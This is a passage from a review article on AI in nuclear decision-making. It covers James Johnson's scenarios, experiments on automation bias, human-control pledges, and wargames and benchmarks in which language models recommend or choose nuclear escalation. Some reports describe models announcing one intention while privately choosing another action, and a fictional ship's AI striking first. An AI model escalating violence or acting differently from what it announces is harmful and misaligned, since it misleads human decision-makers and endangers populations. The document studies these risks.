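| Flash war, 2022 | Leaders in Washington and Beijing | Rates threats and recommends attacks | At every approval, though with only minutes to think |
| Flash war, 2025 | Not stated for the nuclear exchange | Recommends Chinese moves; triggers Taiwan's missile deployment | During two days in which diplomacy could have worked |
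| Island Freedom, 2023 and 2024 | Drones attack the carrier; governments order the later strikes | Starts the fight at sea; helps plan the bomber's attack | Before the raid on Hainan and before the nuclear blast |
| Island Freedom, 2025 | An American ship's AI strikes first; China's nuclear demonstration follows AI advice | Mistakes reconnaissance for an attack; recommends nuclear use | Hardly anywhere, since events outrun the operators' understanding |

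The flash war of 2022 best illustrates Johnson's 2020 argument, because people keep the authority to decide and use it to approve what the software suggests. The earlier "Island Freedom" is mainly a case of inadvertent escalation. AI starts the battle, but Washington makes the decisive mistake when it bombs a base that Beijing associates with its nuclear survival. Human planners could make that mistake without AI.

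In the 2025 versions, machines act before people understand what is happening, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson's original premise that nuclear states will not hand over such decisions. The change also makes the remedy look easier. The policy note recommends human oversight, including several human confirmations before any high-stakes military action. But in the 2022 version leaders did confirm the attacks, so requiring more confirmations might not have been enough to change the outcome.

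### Fiction as a method

Johnson defends these stories at length in the 2024 article. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought a war with AI, so scholars have no cases to count, and statistical models built on past wars are of little help with weapons that have no history of use. Fiction can combine current trends with imagination and make officials question their assumptions. Johnson asks that a scenario use only technology that exists or is in development and follow a sound theory. He says his own scenarios illustrate and test assumptions rather than predict events.

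Johnson acknowledges that such stories rest on claims nobody can falsify, often have contrived endings, and can treat technology as magic. People can also use them to advocate for policies. American think-tanks used *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future war, to argue that American policy should shift towards Asia faster.

Johnson attaches to each of his 2024 scenarios the hypothesis that AI increases the *likelihood* of unintended nuclear use, and concludes that the scenarios support his reading of the paradox. They only illustrate what that reading would look like in practice. A good scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not how likely it is, because the author decides at every step that the next officer agrees. Finding out whether AI raises the risk would require running the same crisis many times, with and without AI.

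### Synthetic foresight

Johnson returned to the subject of AI as an adviser in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), which deals with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Planners have traditionally separated *forecasting*, which estimates how likely an event is, from *foresight*, which imagines many possible futures to prepare for surprise. Generative AI can produce a vivid imagined future with a percentage attached, and Johnson fears that leaders will mistake it for a prediction. He calls such output "synthetic foresight" and sees three risks in it.

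The first is that unlikely catastrophes come to seem normal. Intelligence analysts have often hesitated to predict disasters because such forecasts usually turn out wrong and damage their reputations. Software can generate nuclear scenarios continuously, without this restraint. Johnson also cites wargames in which language models repeatedly escalated.

The second risk is that software assigns hostile intent to an ambiguous act. In 2025 Iran answered American strikes by attacking an American base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but Johnson thinks a generative AI system might have classified the attack only as aggression.

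The third is a feedback loop, in which each forecast helps to produce the evidence for the next. Johnson illustrates it with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system puts the chance of Chinese missile strikes at 82 per cent, so American forces raise their alert level and disperse aircraft. China's system detects this and reports a 91 per cent chance of an American attack, so China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system treats the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95 per cent. The Soviet VRYAN program reinforced fear in a similar way, but only on one side.

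Johnson developed the scenarios with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, partly to expose the models' own assumptions. He says such models lean towards escalation, which may have influenced how the stories end. He also reports that in a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, leaders who received AI recommendations delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning, which counts against his own thesis. He suggests making such pauses a habit, as doctors do when they stop to recheck a diagnosis.

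### Foxes and hedgehogs

In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), Johnson looks at how leaders think to explain why one might question the software and another accept it. He borrows a distinction from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the accuracy of expert predictions. "Hedgehogs" explain events through one big theory, while "foxes" draw on several perspectives and change their minds more readily. Tetlock found that foxes forecast better. Johnson argues that the two types will trust, question or override the same machine advice in different ways, with different consequences for deterrence and escalation.

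This qualifies the 2020 article, in which Johnson expected deference to spread among officers in general as AI proved itself. If cognitive style matters this much, the same system could be dangerous under one president and fairly harmless under the next. Deference might not be the only danger. A hedgehog would see little reason to check software that agreed with their doctrine, and might dismiss a correct warning that contradicted it. A fox might ask for a second opinion when there was no time to get one. An adversary trying to send a signal would also have to guess which type was receiving it.

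Tetlock's experts were not deciding within minutes whether to launch a nuclear weapon, so the distinction between foxes and hedgehogs may not fully apply to leaders in that position. Leaders may also change from one type to the other. In the article on synthetic foresight, Johnson warns that generative AI could make its users more like hedgehogs by presenting one dominant story with great confidence. If so, a government could not solve the problem just by choosing foxes.

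## Criticism, experiments and state policy, 2020 to 2026

Several later studies cite Johnson without discussing the main argument of his 2020 article. Schwartz and Horowitz cite it once, as one of five works on automation bias. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) instead cites Johnson's *AI and the Bomb*, for the idea that hurried decisions and opaque machines could upset deterrence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a different 2020 article by Johnson.

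Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, engage more closely with his ideas, though they also work from the book. They argue that a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI would push states to automate nuclear decisions, and that leaders who overlook the software's limits may rely on it too much. They grant that delegation could also make decisions more rational. Like Johnson, they give reasons to expect over-reliance but do not measure it, and most of the useful evidence comes from research on a slightly different question.

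### The case for AI in nuclear command

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. In Schwartz and Horowitz's summary of the argument, AI could make early warning more accurate, search a country's own NC3 for weaknesses and improve decision-making. It could also help verify arms control agreements, for example by finding nuclear facilities in satellite images.

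Johnson lists some of the same benefits, and Cox and Williams share his opposition to machines that launch weapons. They write that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making" and want a human in the loop both for choosing targets and for using the weapons. They differ from Johnson mainly on how much protection that human provides. Cox and Williams rely on an accountable person to make the moral judgement, with AI supplying better information. Johnson thinks this information may already have determined the decision by the time the person is asked.

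Both could be right about different tasks. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will need repair). People usually have time to notice a bad maintenance forecast. Planning is a harder case because the plans officers write in peacetime largely determine the options a president sees in a crisis.

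In a 2021 survey of 85 specialists by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, a large majority thought, like Johnson, that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. Experiments also give some support to his worry about tampering. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran wargames with military officers, officials and academics, and many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's NC3 did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. However, the weakness did not have to involve AI, and Cox and Williams describe finding and repairing such flaws as one of AI's benefits.

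### Can a machine think like a commander?

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make a more fundamental objection in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, published in the same journal as Johnson. They argue that machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases, while war demands abduction, or inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence at hand, even if nothing like it has happened before.

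A warning officer who has seen a thousand harmless test launches can conclude by induction that the next launch is probably a test too. If the screen shows five incoming missiles, as Petrov's did, the officer has to ask what would explain such a small attack. A faulty satellite may be a better explanation than a first strike, which would presumably involve far more missiles. Hunter and Bowen argue that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, so more data or computing power will not make AI much more useful in command.

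They agree with Johnson that defence leaders misunderstand what AI can do, and they apply their argument to tactical as well as strategic command, which fits his doubts about separating the two. But they attribute the danger to a permanent weakness of the technology, whereas Johnson's 2020 argument requires only that officers come to trust the software. His point about deference could therefore hold even if he is wrong about abduction.

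Newer models weaken Hunter and Bowen's case, which is about "narrow" machine learning. A system can learn from past examples and still produce explanations for new events. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 detected that its opponent, Claude, kept going further than it had announced, and attributed this to poor self-control. That is abduction, although the explanation was probably wrong, since Claude's own reasoning described the escalation as deliberate. In another game, Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as fading resolve, then lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike. After these games, it is hard to argue that such systems cannot reason abductively at all. But they can still do it badly, and a tired officer may find a fluent wrong explanation more persuasive than an alarm with no explanation.

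### Testing the doomsday threat

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Their British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The first version did not mention a nuclear response. In the next, Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO attacks. Either Putin would make the decision to launch, or an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the attack. Members of Parliament (MPs) read both nuclear versions in random order, while members of the public read only one.

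| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if defied | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

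The second public study was a harder test because Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at just under 40 per cent whether or not a machine was in charge, yet they were less willing to stand firm when one was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the other side, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

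Schwartz and Horowitz told every participant who read about the automated system that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on. They did this to test a strong form of the threat, and left the effect of doubt to later research. Their results therefore show what a state might gain from automation that its enemy can see, but Johnson's steering-wheel comparison concerns a state that cannot show its enemy the system.

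The study is also relevant to Johnson's premise that nuclear states will not knowingly let machines decide on a launch. If automated threats work even slightly better, an aggressive leader has a reason to automate launch decisions on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz call the incentive "somewhat limited", given the MPs' answers, and they do not recommend acting on it. Explicit nuclear threats, whether automated or not, increased public support for British military spending, which would hurt Russia in the long run.

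### Do people defer to the software?

Johnson's central claim is about advice, so an experiment on threats cannot test it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from either an AI system or a human. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

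Johnson had expected distrust to fade as a machine proved reliable. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that the user's knowledge of AI also matters, and that a little knowledge may be worse than none. If the same holds for officers, a one-day introduction to AI could do more harm than good. This inference is tentative because the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone, and because the participants were ordinary adults with no nuclear crew around them.

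There is still little evidence comparable to this result for today's language models. In a wargame about Taiwan that Johnson later cited, AI recommendations slowed leaders down, which suggests that leaders don't easily defer to AI. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still listed how people work with such models, and whether the models change their decisions, as a subject for future research.

### Language models in simulated crises

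More is known about what the models themselves recommend. In February 2026 Payne reported on 21 games between three of them: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. A turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
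3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The game revealed both actions at once. Occasionally it replaced a choice with a more violent one, to imitate an accident, and only the side that had suffered the accident knew.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. These moves seldom intimidated opponents, who de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions (which include alerts and threats) and 18 per cent of actions at or above tactical use. No model chose any of the eight options for concession, even when it was losing.

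All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's accident rule escalated a less severe choice. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a model that seemed restrained in a test without a deadline could give very different advice in the kind of crisis Johnson describes.

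The rules probably account for some of the violence. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating was therefore a better way to win than conceding. One of the two leaders was also described in his profile as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) raise a broader objection. They argue that wargames exist to study how people judge and argue under pressure, so a game without people provides data about language models but little evidence about a nuclear war that humans control. They also doubt that the escalation is surprising, because models learn from published writing on strategy, which is full of threats and resolve and has much less on how to stop a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how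 willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

The objection is a fair warning against using these games to forecast wars between human leaders. It applies less to Johnson's argument, which concerns software that advises those leaders. Assessing that risk requires knowing both how the model behaves and what a president or general does with its advice, and Payne's games did not test the second.

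Jensen and colleagues reported less alarming results from a benchmark published in August 2026. They wrote 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers, and tested eight American and Chinese models. On the escalation questions, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use in less than 2 per cent.

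These figures are closer to Payne's than they look. Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers, while Payne counted games with any nuclear use, and games averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. That is still well below Payne's 95 per cent, so the rewards and rivalry in his design presumably contributed too.

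When a model is used as an adviser, the inconsistency of its answers may be a bigger problem than their average. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who saw only one answer would not know this. Asking repeatedly and showing the disagreement would be a simple defence against automation bias, but it would not catch every problem, because Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

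The models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Because no human experts answered the same questions, the benchmark cannot show whether the models are more or less dangerous than the people they would advise.

### What became of the proposed ban

In 2020 Johnson proposed that the great powers agree to ban AI from authorising a nuclear launch. They have since made promises but have not reached a binding agreement. The best-known promise came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In replies to United Nations General Assembly resolution 79/239, which dealt with military AI more broadly, Pakistan supported "meaningful human control" over nuclear use.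 Russia called human control important but opposed putting that phrase into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition.

The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, collects the pledges of seven nuclear-armed states in its fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The fact sheet does not include Israel or North Korea.

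| State | What it has promised | Does the wording reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions (2022) | Yes, through the word "informing" |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | No |
| Russia | A decisive role for human judgement in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |
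| India | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons (2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Support for meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use; endorsement of a 2024 summit statement on military AI that repeats the 2022 wording above | Yes, through the summit statement |

The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, and the commitment again covered the information behind the President's decision. Congress has endorsed a narrower principle that requires human action in carrying out the President's orders. None of the listed pledges includes the other half of Johnson's proposal, a ban on malicious software aimed at an adversary's NC3.

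The most recent promise is also the vaguest. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken literally, this would cover decision support in every branch of the armed forces. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The promise is also weaker than one of human control, because people can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as the leaders were in Johnson's 2022 story of a flash war.

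Even the wording that includes "informing" does not address most of the problem Johnson raises. The Pentagon's definition of a human in the loop describes someone who selects and authorises targets for a weapon, but does not cover what a human should do with a threat assessment written by software. An analyst who forwards the assessment without checking it might count as human involvement. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found little clarity about what states mean by either "human-in-the-loop" or "human control". The Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

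Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep their promises, since automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation, so Lin puts some weight on limits that states impose on themselves.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, for reasons close to Johnson's. An algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that omits the more creative ones, and automation bias may lead them to accept it. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. Auditors could check how often officers had rejected the software's assessment, and whether they had enough time and raw data to do so.
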